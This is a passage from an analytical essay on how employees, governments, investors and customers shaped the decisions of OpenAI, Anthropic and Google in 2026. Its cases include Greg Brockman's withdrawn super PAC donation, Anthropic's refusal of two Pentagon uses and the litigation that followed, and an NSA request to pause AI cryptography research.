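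There is less evidence about Google DeepMind, and most of it concerns military work. In 2018, a protest by thousands of Google employees led the company to give up AI weapons. By May 2026, after a new contract with the Pentagon, Fortune judged that employees' leverage appeared limited. A month later, Fortune reported that defections from Google DeepMind were raising questions about whether its parent company could stay at the forefront of AI. That August, Google replaced Demis Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind. The departures may have contributed to the change, but a company that worries about losing researchers to rivals may respond by speeding up.

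### Brockman's second donation

OpenAI's employees had more success in a dispute about politics. In 2025, Greg Brockman, the company's president, and his wife Anna each gave $12.5 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports candidates friendly to the AI industry. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on US elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. OpenAI employees saw the donations as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. Brockman said he had given the money in a personal capacity. The group expected another $25 million from the couple in 2026.

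No safety framework gives anyone at OpenAI a vote on an executive's donations, so employees could only apply pressure. The order of events matters for judging whether the pressure worked.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | Leading the Future says the second donation will arrive by the end of March |
| March 31 | The first quarter ends without it |
| May | Brockman says in an interview that he disagrees with some of the group's spending; employees confront Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs |
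| June 1 | OpenAI previews a post on political groups to employees and publishes it |
| About June 11 | Brockman tells employees that he has no plans to give more |
| June 30 | The second quarter ends without the donation |
| September 30 | *The New York Times* reports the change |

Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* describes the May meeting as tense. According to one employee, staff pressed Lehane to clarify the company's relationship with the group and raised concerns about some of OpenAI's own policy work.

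On June 1, Jason Kwon, by then OpenAI's chief strategy officer, showed employees a preview of the company's response, according to internal Slack messages reported in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026). OpenAI wrote in the published post, "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views." Transformer found that employees were rather pleased. One of the super PAC's operatives, however, had described OpenAI as a "corporate funder" with "a say". OpenAI denies funding or directing the group.

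Ten days later Brockman himself wrote to the staff, in a message quoted in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). He said he felt terrible that the group kept reflecting on the company and had become "so much of a distraction for people here". He and his wife had given $25 million so far and had "no plans to donate more at this time".

The message is strong evidence that employees' complaints mattered to Brockman, though he was writing to the people who had complained and had a reason to show that he had listened. He had missed the March payment deadline before the confrontation with Lehane, which suggests he had doubts of his own, and he criticized some of the group's spending in May. He may also have been short of cash or simply late. Semafor's headline says employees forced him to back down, which is more than this sequence of events can establish. More likely,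 their complaints led him to decide against a payment he had already delayed.

The Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC that favors stricter rules for AI companies, also said that pressure from inside and outside OpenAI had changed Brockman's mind. It had an interest in saying so. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that seven OpenAI employees had given the group more than $215,000 by July. That is less than 1% of what the Brockmans had given to the other side. If employees' complaints did stop the second donation, they withheld over a hundred times as much money from that side as employees had given to the Guardrails Alliance.

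*OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) found that OpenAI workers' political donations favored the side backed by their main competitor over the side backed by their own president, Greg Brockman. Still, losing the extra $25 million from Brockman had limited practical effect on Leading the Future. It had raised $75.8 million by the end of June without that money, and it had another $50 million backer in the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Brockman also kept the change private, so candidates and lawmakers could still assume until late September that the money would come.

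### Why numbers can matter more than expertise

Employees in general also have an advantage because companies compete fiercely to hire them. In January 2026, several important employees left Thinking Machines Lab, which Mira Murati founded, and returned to OpenAI. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, present this as part of a cutthroat struggle for talent. When researchers can move this easily, executives think about the risk that they will resign even if they don't threaten to.

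Suppose that N employees object to a decision, that a share q of them would leave over it, and that each departure costs the company c. Leaders who care only about this cost will give way if

N × q × c > K

where K is what giving way would cost. In a hypothetical company, each departure costs $5 million. A safety team has 20 members, and half would resign if the company refused them computing power worth $500 million. Their departure would cost $50 million, so the company refuses. Elsewhere in the company, 400 employees object to an executive's political donation, and 5% of them would resign over it. Losing those 20 people would cost $100 million, while dropping the donation costs the company almost nothing, so it gives way.

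But in this example the size of the demand decides the result, because the safety team would also have won if it had objected to the donation, and the 400 employees would have lost if they had asked for the computing power. OpenAI's staff may have prevailed over Brockman partly because the company could easily grant their demand, whereas the Superalignment team asked for one of the things the company needed most. The number of employees becomes decisive when nearly all of them are ready to leave, as in November 2023. Replacing 750 employees at $5 million each would have cost $3.75 billion, and OpenAI might not have survived their departure.

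The formula leaves out several advantages of a large group. Hundreds of employees who have all said the same thing are harder to fire than three researchers. A broad complaint also doesn't depend on confidential information. Any employee could read about Brockman's donations in public records and criticize them. Safety researchers' best evidence is often test results and details of unreleased models, and they risk their jobs if they show it to the wrong person.

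The petition "Pacing the Frontier" combined some of the strengths of both groups. Wang had coined "pacing" as a term for slowing AI development, and the petition popularized it. Korbak and colleagues report that 394 OpenAI employees signed, so an idea that began with a safety specialist gained support well beyond any one team. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026) reports that employees of Anthropic and Google also joined public campaigns on AI policy. Pacing had support at the top of one company too, as Amodei argued for it in an essay that September.

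Signing a petition is a much weaker commitment than promising to resign. The 394 signatories were also about half the number of employees who signed the 2023 letter, though the company had since grown several times larger. Executives may welcome such a petition if the signatories ask governments or all companies to act together, because their own company then has to do nothing until others agree. A demand that OpenAI slow down alone would better test employees' power.

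Employees at large don't always want what safety staff want. In 2023, OpenAI employees used their power to bring back Sam Altman, the chief executive, after the board had dismissed him for a lack of candor. Safety researchers can therefore draw on the bargaining power of hard-to-replace colleagues only if they persuade those colleagues, who must also be willing to risk valuable shares.

The power employees get from being able to resign may not last. Anthropic's policy already includes a threshold for models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers. A company with such models would no longer need to fear those employees resigning, just when it might most need someone inside to object.

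## How much do governments, investors and customers decide?

Outsiders can gain power over an AI company in the same way skilled employees do, by being hard to replace. *The External Control of Organizations* (Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik, 1978) argues that what an organization does depends heavily on what it needs from others. Investors, customers, suppliers and governments provide money, computing power or legal permission, and they can ask for something in return. Such resource dependence gave Microsoft influence over OpenAI in November 2023.

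A resource is critical if the organization couldn't keep working without it, even if it costs very little. Most offices spend little on electricity but would have to close if the power went off. The supplier of a critical resource gains control over the organization when it can decide who gets the resource or how they use it, and the organization has no other source. A government can have this control without supplying anything, because it can write the rules. The supplier has less control if it needs the organization just as much.

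An organization under pressure can comply, or it can resist by going to court, hiding what it does or citing someone else's conflicting demands. It can also reduce its dependence by finding other suppliers and customers, merging with one or lobbying for different rules. As with Cyert and March's bargains, almost any outcome fits the theory afterward, so it helps to estimate how dependent the organization is before looking at the result.

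### Anthropic and the Pentagon

By early 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, each had something the other wanted. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Judge Rita Lin set out these undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

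In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon already permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to allow two uses: lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Dario Amodei defended Anthropic's restrictions on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance in emails to the Pentagon. He wrote that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written to address what AI made possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The objection to autonomous warfare is about technical safety, and a more reliable model could resolve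 it. The objection to surveillance is only partly technical, because a more capable model would make mass surveillance easier. Anthropic also said that giving up the restrictions "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

The restrictions existed only in a contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular military operation. The dispute was therefore mainly about whether a supplier could set any limits. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told Anthropic on February 24 that the Pentagon's other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over it.

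At the same meeting, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but he gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Anthropic both as a danger and as essential to national security. In Pfeffer and Salancik's terms, the threat to use the Act revealed that the Pentagon depended on Anthropic.

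Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth also banned defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

The ban on contractors could have done much more damage than losing the Pentagon as a customer. Suppose an AI company earns $10 billion a year, including $100 million from the Pentagon and $3 billion from companies that also sell to the Pentagon. Losing the contract would cost it 1% of its revenue, but a ban on contractors would put 31% at risk. The company could also lose suppliers. Amazon and Google, for example, both sell computing power to Anthropic and work for the Pentagon.

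### OpenAI, Google and "We Will Not Be Divided"

OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon within hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed, seemingly on terms that Anthropic had rejected (Fortune, 2026). Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater" and Sam Altman's public statements about it "straight up lies". Altman responded indirectly, saying it was "bad for society" when companies abandoned democratic norms because they disliked who was in power.

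Altman's objection raises a real problem, since few people would want a chief executive to set military policy. But a company can decline to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe without deciding what the government does instead. Amodei had accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

Employees at OpenAI and Google tried to stop the Pentagon from playing the companies off against one another. Their open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asked both companies' leaders to "stand together to continue to refuse" the use of their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. The Decoder counted nearly 50 signatories from OpenAI and 175 from Google at an early stage. TechRadar's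 *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that the total reached almost a thousand after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

The letter's strategy follows from resource dependence. The Pentagon could manage without Anthropic because it had other suppliers, so losing all three leading companies at once would have been much more serious. The Pentagon could still have turned to Meta or xAI, though their models were probably weaker. The strategy also required each company to turn down business that a rival might then accept, and OpenAI was not willing to turn it down.

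More than 100 of Google's AI employees separately asked Jeff Dean, its chief scientist, for the same two limits. In April, over 560 Google employees urged Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to refuse classified military work entirely. ICTbusiness' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use* reports that they included more than 20 directors, vice presidents and senior researchers from Google DeepMind. Google was then reportedly close to a classified deal without the protections Anthropic had wanted, and by May it had a new Pentagon contract. Google had dropped its pledge against AI weapons the year before, so its leaders did not have to abandon a public rule.

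### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued, and its two main cases have had opposite results. On August 27, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it. She found no real basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its models. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Soon after the February measures, the Pentagon was still pursuing a contract with Anthropic and wrote that "we are very close here". Lin also ruled that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors from doing business with the company.

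A federal appeals court in Washington reached a different conclusion on September 25, ruling 2–1 for the Pentagon on a parallel designation under another law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from performing national security tasks (Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defense work.

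On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argues that the ruling exposes businesses to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

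A victory might not bring the Pentagon back as Anthropic's customer. Lin's ruling left it free to choose other suppliers, and by June it had finished about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. But replacing Claude took months. On March 6 the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026)), and it was apparently still removing Claude in late September, after the deadline.

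Anthropic kept its two restrictions and lost a large customer. It was still able to sell shares to the public in November, which suggests that the Pentagon's own business was not critical to it. Its dependence on companies that also work for the Pentagon was probably more serious. Lin had blocked the government's measures while the California case continued, so nobody knows how Anthropic would have fared under the full ban.

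### A request to stop breaking codes

In the dispute over Claude's military uses, one part of the government wanted fewer restrictions. Later that year, another part wanted AI companies to be more careful.

Anthropic had been open about its early work on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) described new attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

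Later findings were more serious. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

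The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the US government and helps protect its communications, had meanwhile asked the companies to pause this research. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the research, and that it was unclear whether all the companies had complied. But two unnamed sources told Reuters that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all paused, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. One source said Anthropic paused in October, and Google's work reportedly nearly stopped in November.

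| Subject | What the joint statement promised | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| The findings | Restricted access, with no publication of methods | Which algorithms are weak |
| Further research | Tighter security around the most capable models | Any pause, or any duty to ask the NSA first |
| Customers and staff | More safeguards against using models to develop new attacks | How outsiders could check the safeguards |
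| The companies' own systems | A move to the newer standards by the first half of 2027 | |

The statement doesn't mention a pause, but that isn't strong evidence against the reports, because the companies had consulted the government about what to make public. In the statement, the companies do argue against pausing, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If they paused even though they publicly considered it of limited use, that suggests outside pressure.

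The pause may also have covered only some research. On November 30, Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on some of the newer standards, though independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, *The world is not ending*, 2026). If its research had been on hold since October, Anthropic was either publishing older results or still free to do some kinds of work.

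The NSA can influence these companies without being a customer. VandeHei reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He doesn't name the models, so outsiders can't check the claim. But a company that expects the government to review its next model has good reason to treat the government's requests as orders. The NSA is also considering security clearances for people who do sensitive cryptography research, and a right to see important findings first. Altman said the government had "correctly" decided that it should settle such questions.

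Outside pressure can't explain everything the companies did. They found and reported the weaknesses before the NSA asked for a pause, and they had their own reasons not to publish a way to attack systems that people were using. The pause probably cost them little revenue, since they don't sell code-breaking.

### Ordinary customers and investors

Lin's order also describes a customer that had no power to threaten a ban. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. When Anthropic learned of this, it worked with the government and its partners to make the model usable for the agency's work. Nothing in the court record suggests that the agency was unhappy with the result.

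In this case Anthropic relaxed a restriction because a customer was having difficulty, apparently without any threats. An agency that studies diseases probably has good reasons to ask questions that Anthropic wouldn't want Claude to answer for everyone, so the company could help the agency without defeating the purpose of the safeguard. Most customers may influence companies this way, by complaining about refusals that the company then settles one at a time.

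Investors are harder to link to a particular safety decision. In the earlier cases, Microsoft demanded revenue and SoftBank demanded a new corporate structure. These demands affected who controlled OpenAI and what it worked on, but neither investor asked it to remove a specific safeguard. The attorneys general, by contrast, obtained specific safety conditions in 2025.

When OpenAI prepared to sell shares, it had to convince investors that its business was growing and governments that its models were safe. In September 2026 it announced that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that only trusted testers would get the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities at first (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)). Investors may have disliked losing sales, or they may have feared a disastrous cyberattack just before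 the listing. OpenAI's decision is consistent with either, so we can't infer from it what investors wanted.

### How much choice do leaders have?

Pfeffer and Salancik thought that people give leaders too much credit and blame for results that outsiders largely determine. Much of what happened in 2026 supports them. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reportedly stopped cryptography research when the NSA asked. OpenAI and Google also accepted Pentagon contracts despite their employees' objections. Anthropic's refusal did not keep AI out of the military, because a rival took its place almost immediately. A chief executive who expects a rival to step in may reasonably conclude that refusing would only hurt the company.

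But the companies did not all respond alike.

| Government demand in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow all lawful military uses | Refused two uses | Made a deal, on disputed terms | Made a deal, reportedly without Anthropic's protections |
| Pause cryptography research | Reportedly paused | Reportedly paused | Reportedly paused |
| Sign the White House accord on AI | Signed | Signed | Signed |

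The accord, which the companies' leaders signed on September 29, commits the companies to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. It is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Amodei signed four days after losing the appeal in Washington. He was evidently willing to work with an administration he was suing, as long as it didn't ask for the two uses he had refused.

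The military contracts are the best evidence that leaders have a choice. Anthropic knew what the government was threatening and refused anyway, though it risked losing far more than one contract. Its refusal is hard to explain by outside pressure alone and makes more sense if its leaders believed what they said about the two uses, which they had prohibited in every version of the Pentagon's policy.

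The comparison is much weaker evidence about why Anthropic chose differently, because the three companies faced different pressures. OpenAI made its deal after seeing Anthropic punished, when the Pentagon badly needed a replacement and could offer more. Google had a much bigger business to protect, including its sales of computing power to the government.

Anthropic may also have refused in order to keep its researchers. Many of them joined because of its reputation for safety, and Amodei says that responsible practices help it recruit. If giving way to the government would have driven some researchers to resign, Anthropic was choosing between two groups it depended on, and Pfeffer and Salancik's theory could explain the refusal without appealing to moral conviction. But those researchers had joined because of the company's stated values, so its values and its commercial interest would both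 have favored refusing.

Amodei's personal influence is just as hard to separate from the company's. He wrote the emails and announced the refusal, but he founded Anthropic with people who shared his views and would probably have objected if he had agreed. OpenAI's and Google's internal messages about their own Pentagon deals would help separate the two, particularly if they showed whether anyone with authority had argued for the same two limits and lost. A better test would be a new chief executive at Anthropic facing the same demand and threats.
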